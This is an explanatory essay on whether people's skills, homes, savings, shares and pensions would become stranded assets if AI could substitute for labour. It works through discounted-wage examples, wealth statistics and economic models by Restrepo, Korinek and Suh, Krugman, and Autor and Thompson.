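# Which human-held assets keep their value once AI can substitute for labor

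## What is a stranded asset, and what do ordinary people own that could become one?

A stranded asset is one that loses value earlier or faster than its holder expected because the conditions that made it profitable have changed. The term grew out of utility regulation and became common in climate finance, where it describes coal mines, oil fields and power stations that new laws or cheaper rivals may close before their owners recover their investment. Most people's largest asset is their human capital, meaning their skills and capacity to work, which economists value as the discounted sum of their future wages. Human capital could become stranded if companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all economically valuable work that people do, given enough computing resources. Employers could then buy from machines the work they now buy from people, and human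 capital could lose much of its value within a single career.

How badly that would hurt people depends on what else they own. The effect on homes, savings, shares, pensions and state benefits would differ. People might also need bargaining power to keep these assets, meaning the ability to win better terms because the other side would lose something by refusing.

### From power plants to unburnable carbon

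Owners have long lost money on equipment that newer products made obsolete. A more acute case arose when governments opened electricity markets to competition. Power companies had built plants expecting regulated prices to repay them over decades, but market prices were too low to do so. Utility regulators called the shortfall stranded costs. Participants at an Oxford forum discussed both product obsolescence and stranded costs as part of the development of the stranded-asset concept, according to the Smith School's *Summary of Proceedings* (2022).

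In the early 2010s the Carbon Tracker Initiative, a London think tank, brought the idea of stranded assets to investors by pointing out that the world had more coal, oil and gas in its reserves than it could burn while keeping warming within the limits governments had agreed. Investors who priced those reserves as if all of them would be burned were therefore paying too much. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) calculates that burning the reserves now under development or exploration would exhaust the emissions budget for 1.7°C of warming, even without counting the sites already producing.

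Most writers use the definition from Ben Caldecott and colleagues at Oxford. Caldecott (2014) describes an asset as stranded when it suffers an "unanticipated or premature" write-down or devaluation, or becomes a liability. *Stranded Assets*, a summary from the Lloyd's insurance market in London, uses almost the same wording. The causes Caldecott lists are new resources such as shale gas, regulation such as carbon pricing, the falling cost of solar and wind, changing social norms, and litigation. Several of these don't require a government decision. Cheap solar power can strand a coal plant in a country with no climate policy, and AI would strand human work mainly in the same way, by doing it at lower cost.

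The word "unanticipated" limits the definition to losses that the holder had not already priced in. A buyer who knows that a mine will close in ten years pays a price based on ten years of output, so the closure causes no extra loss.

Estimates of fossil-fuel losses vary a good deal. In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues estimate that a plausible shift in expected climate policy would cut the present value of profits from oil and gas fields by more than $1 trillion, compared with what investors expected when they financed the fields. They traced the loss from 43,439 production assets through a network of 1.8 million companies to the final owners. Governments would directly bear $484 billion of it, about a third, according to the University of Exeter, and individuals would bear the rest through shares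 and funds. RenewEconomy, a trade publication, reported that pension funds alone would lose about $282 billion.

Bloomberg Law's *Investors Risk $2.3 Trillion of Stranded Fossil Fuel Assets* (2025) reports on a newer analysis by the UK Sustainable Investment and Finance Association and Transition Risk Exeter, which estimates that stranded fossil fuel assets will total $2.3 trillion by the end of the next decade. Professional Pensions, a British trade title, reports that the analysts' figure five years earlier was $1.4 trillion and puts British exposure at about £2,595 per working adult. For a 1.5°C limit, Gómez-Carrera and colleagues cite a range of $7 trillion to $12 trillion for oil and gas production. The estimates differ more because of their scenarios than because of their methods. An LSE explainer notes that an oil company may move into renewable energy in time, while a coal company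 may be surprised by how fast its customers leave.

Private owners can mostly absorb the loss, whatever the total. Wealthy investors in the rich countries of the OECD hold most of the exposed assets, and Gómez-Carrera and colleagues estimate their loss at only about 0.4% of their net worth. A worker whose wage falls usually doesn't have the many other assets that these investors own.

### What makes an asset easy to strand

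An asset is easily stranded when it lasts a long time, has only one use, and requires most of its spending before it earns anything. A gas pipeline has all three traits. Companies design most fossil-fuel facilities to run for twenty to forty years, which leaves decades for conditions to change. A pipeline from a gas field to a port has little other use if the gas stops flowing. Its builder spends most of the money up front and cannot undo that spending if prices later fall.

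The last trait also explains why stranded assets often keep running. Once a plant is built, its owner is better off operating it as long as revenue covers fuel, staff and repairs, even if that revenue never repays the construction loan. So prices can fall a long way before output does, and the owner takes the loss in the meantime. A delivery van is much safer because it wears out within several years and its owner can switch from carrying parcels to carrying furniture.

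Human skills share these traits to varying degrees. A working life can last half a century, and students pay for their training in fees and forgone wages, mostly before they earn a full salary. Some skills are much more specific than others. Literacy is useful in almost any job, while expertise in one company's billing software is useful in a few. Past technologies mostly stranded specific skills, and workers who lost a trade could fall back on general abilities that other employers still wanted. AGI would, by definition, compete with those general abilities too.

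### A working life priced as an asset

Treating people as holders of capital is an old idea in economics. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) traces it to Theodore Schultz in 1961 and Gary Becker in 1962. The valuation works as it would for a bond. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because a smaller sum invested today would grow into it: at 3% interest, $97.09 becomes $100 in a year. So each future wage shrinks by the discount rate, once for every year of waiting, and the sum of the shrunken wages is the value of the person's human capital:

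H = w₁/(1 + r) + w₂/(1 + r)² + … + wₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here w₁ is the wage in the first year, r is the discount rate and n is the number of working years left.

A worker who earns $60,000 a year for 35 more years, with no raises, would make $2.1 million in total. Discounted at 3% a year, those wages are worth about $1.29 million today. The table shows how several changes would affect that present value.

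| What changes | Value today | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.29 million | – |
| Wages halve after year 10 | $0.90 million | 30% |
| Wages halve after year 25 | $1.17 million | 9% |
| Wages stop after year 10 | $0.51 million | 60% |
| Wages stay the same, discount rate rises to 6% | $0.87 million | 33% |

The timing of a cut matters almost as much as its size. If pay halves in year 10, this worker loses three times as much as if it halves in year 25, because more working years remain and the nearer years count for more in the sum. A colleague ten years from retirement loses nothing if the cut comes after year 10, while a new graduate is exposed to nearly the full loss.

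The size of the surprise loss also depends on what the worker expected. If the worker had already given even odds to a halving of income after year 10, a sensible valuation would have been about $1.09 million, midway between the two outcomes. The halving would then bring a surprise loss of roughly 18% instead of 30%. Income would fall by just as much, but the valuation would already have reflected part of the loss.

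The last row needs a separate explanation because no employer has cut anything. An AI boom could raise interest rates if companies competed for money to build data centers, and a higher rate lowers the present value of payments far in the future. The worker's monthly pay stays the same, but the worker can borrow less against it. A household able to put $15,000 a year toward a 30-year mortgage can borrow about $294,000 at 3% and about $206,000 at 6%. People who already hold cash gain, since their money earns twice as much interest at 6% as at 3%.

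The official method for valuing human capital has the same structure, and AI could make one of its assumptions false. The World Bank's statisticians take wages by age, sex and education from household surveys, adjust for the chance of dying and of being out of work, stop counting earnings at age 65 and discount at 4%. At that rate the example worker's human capital is worth about $1.12 million. To estimate what a 30-year-old man will earn at 50, the statisticians use what 50-year-old men with the same education earn today, and they assume no wage growth. This is sensible for comparing countries, but the estimates don't account for AI raising or lowering wages. A worker who uses such a table to estimate personal wealth is assuming that the labor market of 2050 will pay as today's does.

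### Where the analogy breaks

Economists have no settled formal theory of human capital as a stranded asset. They do have a theory of human capital, research on workers who lose their jobs, and research on stranded fossil fuels. Combining these gives an analogy that helps organize questions. The analogy fails in places, and the differences mostly leave the worker worse off.

An owner who doubts an oil field's future can sell it to a more optimistic buyer, but a worker cannot sell a future career. Modern law forbids people to sell themselves, and lenders who advance money against future earnings do so on narrow terms. Workers also cannot diversify as investors can, because each person has one set of skills, usually in one occupation and one country. Unemployment insurance covers months between jobs, but private insurers would struggle to cover a decades-long fall in wages because it would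 hit most of their customers at once.

The largest difference is that an oil company can close a field that no longer pays and stop spending on it, while a person whose work no longer pays still has to eat. Suppose the worker in the example needs $40,000 a year for household necessities. The old wage leaves $20,000 a year, and 35 years of that surplus is worth about $430,000, discounted at 3%. If the wage halves after year 10, the surplus becomes a shortfall of $10,000 a year, and the value of the whole stream drops to about $41,000, a loss of some 90%. An oil field with the same cash flows would close after year 10 and be worth about $171,000. The 30% loss in the table therefore understates the harm to anyone who spends mostly on necessities.

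People have some advantages over a stranded pipeline. They can retrain, move, or take up work that did not exist when they finished school. Their skills also remain useful outside the market. The World Bank acknowledges that its human capital figures leave out the childcare, food preparation and home repair that people do for their own households, an omission that mostly lowers the measured wealth of women. Someone who cooks well or can mend a roof keeps that benefit whatever happens to wages, but cannot use it to pay a mortgage.

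### What households own

By the World Bank's measure, human capital made up 60% of the world's wealth in 2020, down from 61% in 1995. Produced capital, such as buildings, machines, roads and urban land, made up 32%, and oil, gas, coal, metals and minerals made up 2%. Research on stranded assets developed around this last category, which is about one-thirtieth the size of human capital, the category AGI would threaten. The gap is slightly smaller than that, because rigs and refineries count as produced capital.

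| Country group | Human capital as a share of wealth, 1995 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 30% | 50% |
| Lower middle income | 44% | 54% |
| Upper middle income | 53% | 61% |
| High income, OECD | 63% | 61% |
| High income, outside the OECD | 61% | 65% |

Poorer countries have become more dependent on wages, as rich countries already are, just as that dependence may become riskier. The dollar amount at stake per person is far larger in rich countries. Human capital per inhabitant is about $331,000 in high-income OECD countries and about $5,200 in low-income countries, in 2019 dollars.

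These figures depend on the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to wages and other compensation for work, because the World Bank scales its survey data to national totals for labor earnings. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues put the worldwide labor share at 61% in 1980 and 53% in 2025. This decline shows that work can lose value as an asset for decades without any single shock. It began long before capable AI, so it is not evidence that machines are already replacing people in general.

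Other wealth statistics leave out human capital, and by those measures most people own very little. The richest tenth of the world's adults own 75% of personal wealth, meaning financial assets, homes and land minus debts, and the poorest half own 2%. The poorest half receive 8% of income, and the gap between their shares of income and wealth gives a rough idea of how much poorer people depend on work and benefits. In every world region, the poorest half own between 1% and 5% of the region's personal wealth, and in North America and Oceania they own 1%. Poorer households' assets are mostly housing and bank deposits.

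The United States publishes the most detailed regular data on this. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains how its staff divide the national balance sheet among wealth groups, using a household survey conducted every three years. They interpolate between surveys and forecast after the latest one, so the newest quarters are partly estimates.

In the third quarter of 2025, the bottom half of American households held $4.82 trillion of real estate, according to *Real Estate Held by the Bottom 50%* from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. They also held $3.38 trillion of financial assets, from deposits to pensions, according to FRED's *Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%*. Together, these holdings average roughly $125,000 for each of some 65 million households before mortgages and other debts, or about two years of the example worker's wages. The richest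 1% had a net worth of $54.5 trillion, after debts, in the same quarter, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*.

Shares would pass on the profits of AI companies more directly than any other asset, and they are also the most unequally held of these assets. The poorer half of households held $314 billion of shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026 and $374 billion in the second, according to FRED's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%*. In FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series, their first-quarter stake was 1.1% of all such holdings. The next 40% of households held 11.6% in the matching series, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth.

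Pensions are spread more widely. A defined-contribution pension is an account, such as an American 401(k), whose payout depends on what the holder saved and how the investments did. Households between the middle and the top tenth held 39.5% of these pensions in early 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 50th to 90th* percentiles. That was more than three times their share of directly held stock. The top 1% held only about 12%, based on the sum of the series for the 99th to 99.9th percentiles and the top 0.1%. Retirement accounts are therefore the main way the middle class owns companies. Many people in the bottom half have little or nothing in these accounts.

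### Claims that are not property

People also hold claims that appear on none of these balance sheets, and the clearest example is a state old-age pension. A pension of $24,000 a year for 20 years, discounted at 3%, is worth about $357,000 on the day it starts. That is nearly three times the $125,000 in homes and financial assets that an average household in the American bottom half holds. For many retired people the pension is their largest asset, though they cannot sell it or leave it to a child, and a parliament can change its terms.

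Public services work in a similar way. A child at a public school receives something of value each year without holding a title to it. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues estimate that average education spending per child in 2025 was €220 in Sub-Saharan Africa, €7,430 in Europe and €9,020 in North America and Oceania, adjusted for price differences. In low-income countries, where AI would also threaten wages, three people in four have no public pension, benefit or other social protection to fall back on.

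The strength of such claims depends on what backs them. In East Asia, public wealth minus public debt equals about 240% of a year's national income. In Europe it is close to zero, and in North America and Oceania it is about −14%, meaning that governments owe more than they own. A state in that position pays its pensions out of current taxes or new borrowing. Where much of the revenue comes from taxes on wages, a fall in wages would reduce both workers' incomes and the money available for their pensions.

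### Three tests for any asset

The same three questions apply to assets as different as an oil share, a nursing qualification, a flat and a state pension, and the answers give some idea of which would hold their value if AGI arrived.

Whether an asset keeps its value depends partly on its replication cost, which is what it would cost to have machines do the same work or make the same thing. This sets a ceiling on the asset's price, because a buyer who cares only about the result will not pay a person more than the machine costs. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and an AI system can do an hour's worth of the same work for $2 of computing power. The bookkeeper's wage for that work can then stay above $2 only while custom, law or slow adoption protects it, or while clients want a human for some other reason. The ceiling falls when chips get cheaper and rises when AI companies bid for the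 same chips. Assets with a high replication cost can earn rent, which is income from owning something scarce beyond what is needed to keep it in use, but that income soon disappears if machines can copy the asset cheaply.

An asset's value also depends on whether demand for it rises as AI output grows. Two things are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink, and substitutes when one can take the other's place, as with ink from rival makers. An asset can go from being a complement to AI to being a substitute for it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how this could happen to human cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it can do every job. Before it arrives, AI raises output, but human cognitive work remains essential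 and relatively scarce, so it limits how much the economy can produce. Once AI can broadly substitute for that work, physical capital such as compute and robots becomes the limit instead.

The switch may not be smooth. In one model, AI's share of output can soar for a while before shortages of physical capital hold it back. The size of this temporary rise depends on how much of the machinery built for human operators AI can also run. The model does not predict when this would happen, but the result suggests caution about any asset that is valuable because it is the current bottleneck, since the bottleneck can move within the asset's lifetime.

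A holder's risk also depends on whether they can sell, spread or enforce the claim. Selling lets them get out before others see the loss coming. Spreading keeps one bad outcome from taking everything. Enforcing means making the other side pay, usually through a court or a government. A holder may be able to do some of these but not others. A homeowner can sell and has a strong legal title, but may have nearly everything in one building. A pensioner cannot sell the state pension and depends on voters to enforce it, although its cost is spread across a whole country's taxpayers. A wage earner can enforce a contract for work already done, but cannot sell their future earnings or force anyone to keep employing them.

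Property rights are easy to take for granted in rich countries, where they are usually enforced. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that people and very capable AI systems could both accumulate physical capital, as long as the AI respects human property rights. Even if data centers are scarce, a share in one is valuable to its owner only if that ownership is enforced.

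## What sets a worker's wage once machines can do every job?

The cost of replicating a person's work with AI caps their wage, and that cost depends on how much computing the job takes and what else that computing could produce. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy with AGI and a growing supply of compute, the computing resources that AI systems run on. He finds that people would still earn a wage, but that it would no longer be linked to economic growth, and that labor's share of income would shrink toward zero. Restrepo sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company.

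### Work done by people or by compute

In Restrepo's model, people and computers can both supply any kind of work. A person does one unit of it in a given time. A computer does the same unit by using up α units of compute. The total amount of some kind of work, ω, is therefore

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L is the human labor and Q the compute that go into it. An infinite α means that no amount of compute will do the job. By Restrepo's definition, AGI has arrived once α is finite for every kind of work. People may still keep some jobs after that, because a job with a very large α would use compute that could produce more elsewhere.

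Restrepo includes physical work by treating compute as a bundle that also contains energy. He includes therapy and nursing by assuming that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. Athletes are a hard case for that assumption, since spectators pay to watch people compete.

The model also separates work by how much growth depends on it. Bottleneck work must either expand along with the economy or become endlessly more expensive. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity without holding the economy back or soaring in price. He suggests crafts, hospitality and academic economics as examples. He regards both lists as illustrative, since future tastes will decide which work belongs in each group.

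Machines end up doing at least part of every bottleneck task. If only people did some essential task, the number of workers would keep its output fixed while everything else grew. Its price would rise until it became profitable to use compute for it.

### From multiplying to adding

A small invented economy shows what this does to wages. Suppose its output depends on designs and repairs, both of them bottlenecks:

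output = √(designs × repairs)

There are 100 workers, and each can do one design or one repair a day. A machine needs one unit of compute for a design and four for a repair. Without machines, 50 workers would design and 50 would repair, output would be 50, and each worker would earn 0.5.

If machines do the designs and only people can do repairs, output is √(compute × 100), where 100 is the amount of human labor. More compute produces more designs, which makes each repair more valuable and raises the wage.

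Once machines can do repairs as well, a worker who does a repair saves four units of compute. The 100 workers are worth as much to the economy as 400 extra units, and the best plan splits the combined total evenly between the two tasks. That gives

output = (compute + 400) / 4

Once machines can do every job, workers and compute are perfect substitutes. One more worker adds as much output as four more units of compute. Each unit of compute adds a quarter of a unit of output, so the wage is 1 unit of output. It stays at 1 however much compute there is.

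| Units of compute | Output if only people repair | Wage | Labor share | Output if machines repair too | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 2 | 50% | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| 6,400 | 800 | 4 | 50% | 1,700 | 1 | 6% |

Restrepo proves the same result for any economy with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. When all work is a bottleneck, long-run output is

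Y = A × (Q + the sum of CEU(s) × H(s) over all skills s)

Once machines can do every job, the wage of a worker with skill s is the value of the compute that the worker saves, A × CEU(s). A is the output that one unit of compute yields. CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one such worker in the work they can do that takes the most compute. The wage stays above zero because compute is scarce and has other uses.

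The labor share falls because the wage bill stays constant while Q grows. The labor share is at most people's compute-equivalent units divided by the sum of those units and all the compute in the world.

The cap also applies to supplementary work. People may keep such work, but only while they charge less than the compute would cost, because above that price somebody would automate it.

### What comparative advantage does and does not promise

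Economists often answer fears of machine competition with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to produce. Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version with humans and ants in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* However weak the ants are, humans have better things to do with their time, so a useful trade between them may exist.

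In the invented economy, with 1,600 units of compute, machines alone would produce 400 and people alone 50, while together they produce 500. Trade therefore adds 50, all of which goes to the workers, who together earn 100 instead of 50. With 1.6 million units of compute, trade still adds exactly 50. The principle guarantees a gain from trade, but not that the gain will grow.

The wage gain from machines depends on how much the compute they need differs between tasks. A repair takes them four times as much compute as a design, so people gain by doing repairs. If engineers cut the compute needed for a repair to one unit, the same as for a design, the gain would vanish and the wage would fall to 0.5, its level without machines.

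People and machines need not both specialize completely, so there may be no essential job left to people alone. Restrepo explains that Ricardo's example of trade between two countries requires only one of them to specialize. A country with vast resources makes both goods, and its costs set the price at which the small country trades. In an AGI economy, the stock of compute corresponds to the large country and people to the small one.

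In a second version of the model, wages could still rise because AI also does scientific research, and better technology makes every input more productive, including labor. If compute grows at a rate g, technology improves at g/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Restrepo stresses that output then grows faster than compute. His equation also implies that wages grow at the same pace as technology. With compute growing 20% a year and β equal to 2, wages would grow 10% a year and output 30%. Workers would get richer quickly, though the labor share would still go to zero. Whether pay stagnates after AGI therefore depends a good deal on whether machines keep making discoveries.

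### How much compute would it take?

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second, or 80,000 to 8 million times as many as the computers. Compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them. At that point the ceiling on the labor share would be 50%, and ten doublings later it would be about 0.1%.

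The figure for computers is an estimate for early 2023, but current spending allows a rough update. A typical 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion, according to a study quoted by the economist Paul Krugman (2026) in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*. Such a campus could run about 140,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and draw roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling. Goldman Sachs economists expect about $600 billion of AI investment in 2026, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). That would buy 73 such campuses, which together could perform about 10²² operations per second. One year's spending may add ten times Restrepo's total, which would leave a gap of at most 13 to 20 doublings.

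If compute doubled every year, machines would match people's raw brainpower between about 2039 and 2046. But thirteen years of doubling is an eight-thousandfold increase. Spending cannot grow that much, so most of the increase would have to come from cheaper computing. In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that chips will keep improving fast enough. Yearly gains in the performance of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but the commentators expect them to reach the same physical limits.

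Brain operations are also a poor measure of what it costs to replace a worker. By this count, a person who multiplies two long numbers in ten seconds uses at least 10¹⁷ operations, while a chip needs only one. For other tasks, a machine may need far more operations than the brain. The cost also depends on algorithms. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

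The uncertainty is large when expressed as a wage. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the ten needed to match the low estimate of a brain cost $20 an hour, and the thousand needed to match the high estimate cost $2,000. In the earlier example, a machine could do an hour of the bookkeeper's work for $2, the hourly rent on one chip. So the doublings describe when machines would match people in aggregate, and a particular occupation could reach its cap much earlier.

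### A gradual squeeze or a sudden drop

Long before machines can do every job, the wage for a particular skill depends on what limits automation. Restrepo compares two extreme cases. In one, the methods for automating work exist, but there isn't enough compute to use them widely. In the other, compute is plentiful, and each job is automated once someone works out how.

Where compute is scarce, change is gradual. Suppose the repair software in the invented economy exists from the start, when there are only 100 units of compute. A machine repair takes four units at 0.5 each, so it costs 2. A worker costs 0.5, so nobody uses the software. As compute becomes more plentiful, its price falls and the wage rises. At 400 units, a repair costs 1 whether a machine or a worker does it. From then on, machines do some of the repairs, and the wage stops rising but never falls.

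The wage for a skill that covers several tasks moves less smoothly. Take a paralegal who files documents, drafts contracts and interviews witnesses, with each task needing more compute than the one before. Firms automate filing when the paralegal's wage reaches the cost of the compute for filing. For a while the wage falls with the price of compute, as paralegals move to drafting and interviews. Once none of them file, the wage rises again until it reaches the cost of the compute for drafting, and firms start automating that too. Firms automate interviews last, and after that the wage stays at the cost of the compute that would replace the paralegal. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

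When automation is limited by algorithms, the wage can drop suddenly. Suppose nobody can build a repair machine until there are 1,600 units of compute. By then, a shortage of repairs is limiting output across the economy, and repairers earn 2. Once the machine arrives, firms adopt it immediately and the wage falls to 1. Output jumps from 400 to 500, but total wages fall from 200 to 100, while the income of compute owners rises from 200 to 400. If the machine had arrived at 6,400 units, the wage would have fallen from 4 to 1.

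Restrepo proves that, in this case, automating the last task open to a skill always lowers that skill's wage. Until then, scarcity raises the pay of people whose work machines cannot do.

The two paths affect human capital very differently. A worker on the gradual path loses future raises, while one on the sudden path may take a loss like the 30% one in the earlier example, where pay halved after ten years. Retraining is also easier to time when pay weakens slowly, because the worker has some warning.

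The real economy will probably mix the two, as Thompson and colleagues argue, because tasks vary so much in the compute and algorithms they need. They cite a 2024 analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, estimating that people would stay cheaper in many of them for decades even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. But vision systems are a narrow case, and a general AI model can spread its development cost over thousands of occupations, which should make automation pay off sooner.

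### Whether harder tasks run out

In both of these cases, Restrepo assumes that machines end up able to do everything. A year earlier, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh asked what would happen if machines could not. They rank the small tasks that make up human work by complexity, and automation gradually moves up the ranking.

Labor's share of income depends on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can be. If there is no limit, machines take over more and more tasks but always leave some to people, and wages can remain a substantial share of income. If there is a limit, because the human brain can only compute so much, machines reach it in finite time and labor's share collapses.

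People have kept inventing new occupations, which seems to support the endless ranking. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, the blogger lydianottingham is at first attracted to that view but then gives reasons to doubt it. New jobs may be made up of old tasks. For example, writing prompts for an AI system sounds like a new task, but it involves deciding what you want, typing, reading the reply and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before AI existed.

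The post also gives the economist Phil Trammell's objection that high wages for tasks machines cannot do make it profitable to fund research into automating those tasks. The labor share could then fall even if complexity has no limit. I find this the more damaging of the two objections because it applies whether or not there is a limit.

Korinek and Suh also consider a society that reserves certain jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even though machines could do them. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", labor stays scarce and wages keep growing after full automation becomes possible. Slowing automation can also raise wages, but the economy gives up a growing fraction of its output.

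### Would workers as a group be worse off?

Restrepo proves that total wages in an AGI economy are at least as high as they were before any automation. Suppose a small group of workers left to produce things the old way in a zone without AGI. With constant returns to scale, even a small group would earn there what it earned before automation. Output in the rest of the economy would fall by the amount of their current wages. A competitive economy already uses its workers as productively as possible, so the move cannot raise total output. Their current wages must therefore be at least as high as their old ones.

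In the invented economy, ten workers in such a zone would produce 5. Outside it they earn 10.

The proof concerns the total, so people with particular skills could still lose a lot. It also compares AGI with an economy that has no compute at all. Thompson and colleagues point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and they consider a gain from here to full automation "much less assured". The repairers, for example, earned 0.5 before there were machines, 2 when machines did only designs, and 1 at the end, so they lost half their pay even though they still earned more than they had without machines. The commentators add that owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their labor contributes, whereas the proof assumes that workers receive this amount.

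It also fails if production needs other scarce inputs, such as land, energy and materials, because people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and even of usable land. He also notes that wages and the income from such inputs, combined, would still rise. That helps a worker who owns some of those inputs, but a tenant who owns none could lose. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals as an input that extra labor, human or artificial, cannot readily produce.

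### The investment that data centers displace

Investment capital may be another scarce input. In Restrepo's model, compute grows without taking resources from anything else. In practice, companies have to build it, and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) stresses in *Financing the AI Buildout* that this is physical work involving data centers, power supplies, cooling and chips. Krugman argues that this construction is already taking capital away from industries that employ far more people.

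The idea goes back to Ricardo. He told Parliament in 1819 that workers had little to fear from machinery, but in the 1821 edition of his main book he wrote that replacing labor with machines is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". Krugman's *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026) presents this as an early case of technology that raises demand for capital and lowers demand for labor. Krugman doubted the more extreme predictions about AI when he published it in June, but by October the scale of spending had made him more pessimistic.

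Krugman's *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) explains that when an economy is close to full employment, companies that want to borrow huge sums have to offer higher interest rates, and other borrowers drop out. Higher rates deter AI companies less than builders of houses or offices, because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, while builders borrow for decades. During the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment rose as well, mostly because foreigners supplied the extra money. Krugman sees no such inflow now.

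An $8.2 billion data-center campus employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running, Krugman writes in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026). The average American worker has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets behind them, so the same money elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Krugman cites a forecast that the largest data-center companies will spend more than $10 trillion through 2032, and he estimates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He thinks the likely result is slower wage growth, and conceivably a fall in real wages, rather than ten million more unemployed, as the same workers compete for fewer openings.

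Goldman's economists found a much smaller effect in August. They estimated that AI borrowing had raised corporate borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points and had perhaps cut other investment by $10 billion. At $700,000 a worker, that is about 14,000 jobs. Krugman posted two months later, and he describes long-term rates as soaring since Goldman's note. Goldman also found that data-center projects, which earn over twice the gross margin of other construction, were drawing labor and equipment away from other building.

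National figures fit either account. Private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of American output since 2018, according to *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) from the Minneapolis Fed, and the share going to housing has fallen while AI spending surged. This could reflect displacement, but the Federal Reserve has also kept interest rates high to fight inflation, which would have hurt housing even without an AI boom.

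Building data centers has created work. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026), a reply to an earlier post by Krugman, shows that construction employment has grown since late 2022 and that construction workers' real wages have risen since mid-2022. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente et al., 2026) finds lasting employment gains in places that get data centers. These local gains could still come at the expense of jobs elsewhere, and Krugman is concerned about the years after construction ends.

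The weakest step in his estimate is the $700,000, which is an average over all kinds of capital. Housing is the investment that has fallen most clearly, and a finished house employs almost nobody. Moving a dollar from houses to data centers therefore eliminates few permanent jobs, though it leaves people with fewer homes. The ten million would be a fair estimate only if data centers mainly displaced factories, shops and offices.

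## How much is an education worth when AI acquires the same skills?

A skill can lose its value long before machines can do every job. After AI learns to draft contracts, a law firm may still need people but stop paying extra for someone who spent years learning to draft them. Like a pipeline, a specialized skill is paid for in advance and has few other uses, but a worker, unlike a pipeline's owner, cannot sell the asset or spread the risk.

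### How long a degree takes to pay for itself

Suppose a degree costs $150,000, counting both fees and the wages the student gives up, and adds $30,000 a year to the graduate's pay. Without discounting, the extra pay would cover the cost in five years. Discounted at 3%, like the wages in the earlier examples, it takes about five and a half. Over a 35-year career, the discounted extra pay is worth about $645,000, more than four times the cost.

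Most of that return comes late, so the degree is a bet on the labor market many years from now. If the extra pay disappears after three years, the graduate has recovered about $85,000 and lost $65,000. If the extra pay halves after three years instead, the degree takes a little over eight years to pay for itself and still earns a good return by retirement. Someone who starts a four-year course in 2027 would graduate in 2031 and need the full $30,000 a year until late 2036 to break even. Students who borrow for the degree still owe the money if they lose the job or the extra pay.

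The financial value of a degree depends on the difference between what graduates and non-graduates earn. If AI cut both groups' pay by $10,000, a degree would still add as much to earnings as before. A degree loses value when AI does the work the graduate trained for, or helps an untrained person do it.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

From the 1980s onward, computers had opposite effects on two similar office jobs. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* starts from the fact that every job combines tasks that need long training with tasks that most workers could do. Accounting clerks once filed papers and added up columns as well as reconciling accounts that did not match. Software took over the filing and arithmetic, and the clerks who remained spent more of their time on the difficult reconciliations. Inventory clerks used to track stock and calculate prices, which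 took some training. Handheld scanners and inventory systems took over that work, leaving the clerks to count stock and fill shelves.

| Occupation | Wage | Employment | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% | +139% |

The last column combines the other two. Economists usually expect automation to reduce demand for some workers, which would lower both their wages and their employment. Autor and Thompson add an effect on the supply of workers. If automation leaves only the hard tasks, fewer people qualify, so the job pays more and employs fewer people. Many more people qualify when only the easy tasks remain, and the newcomers hold down the wage.

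Skills can lose their value even in a growing occupation. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, but anyone who had trained to track and price stock by hand lost the advantage of that training.

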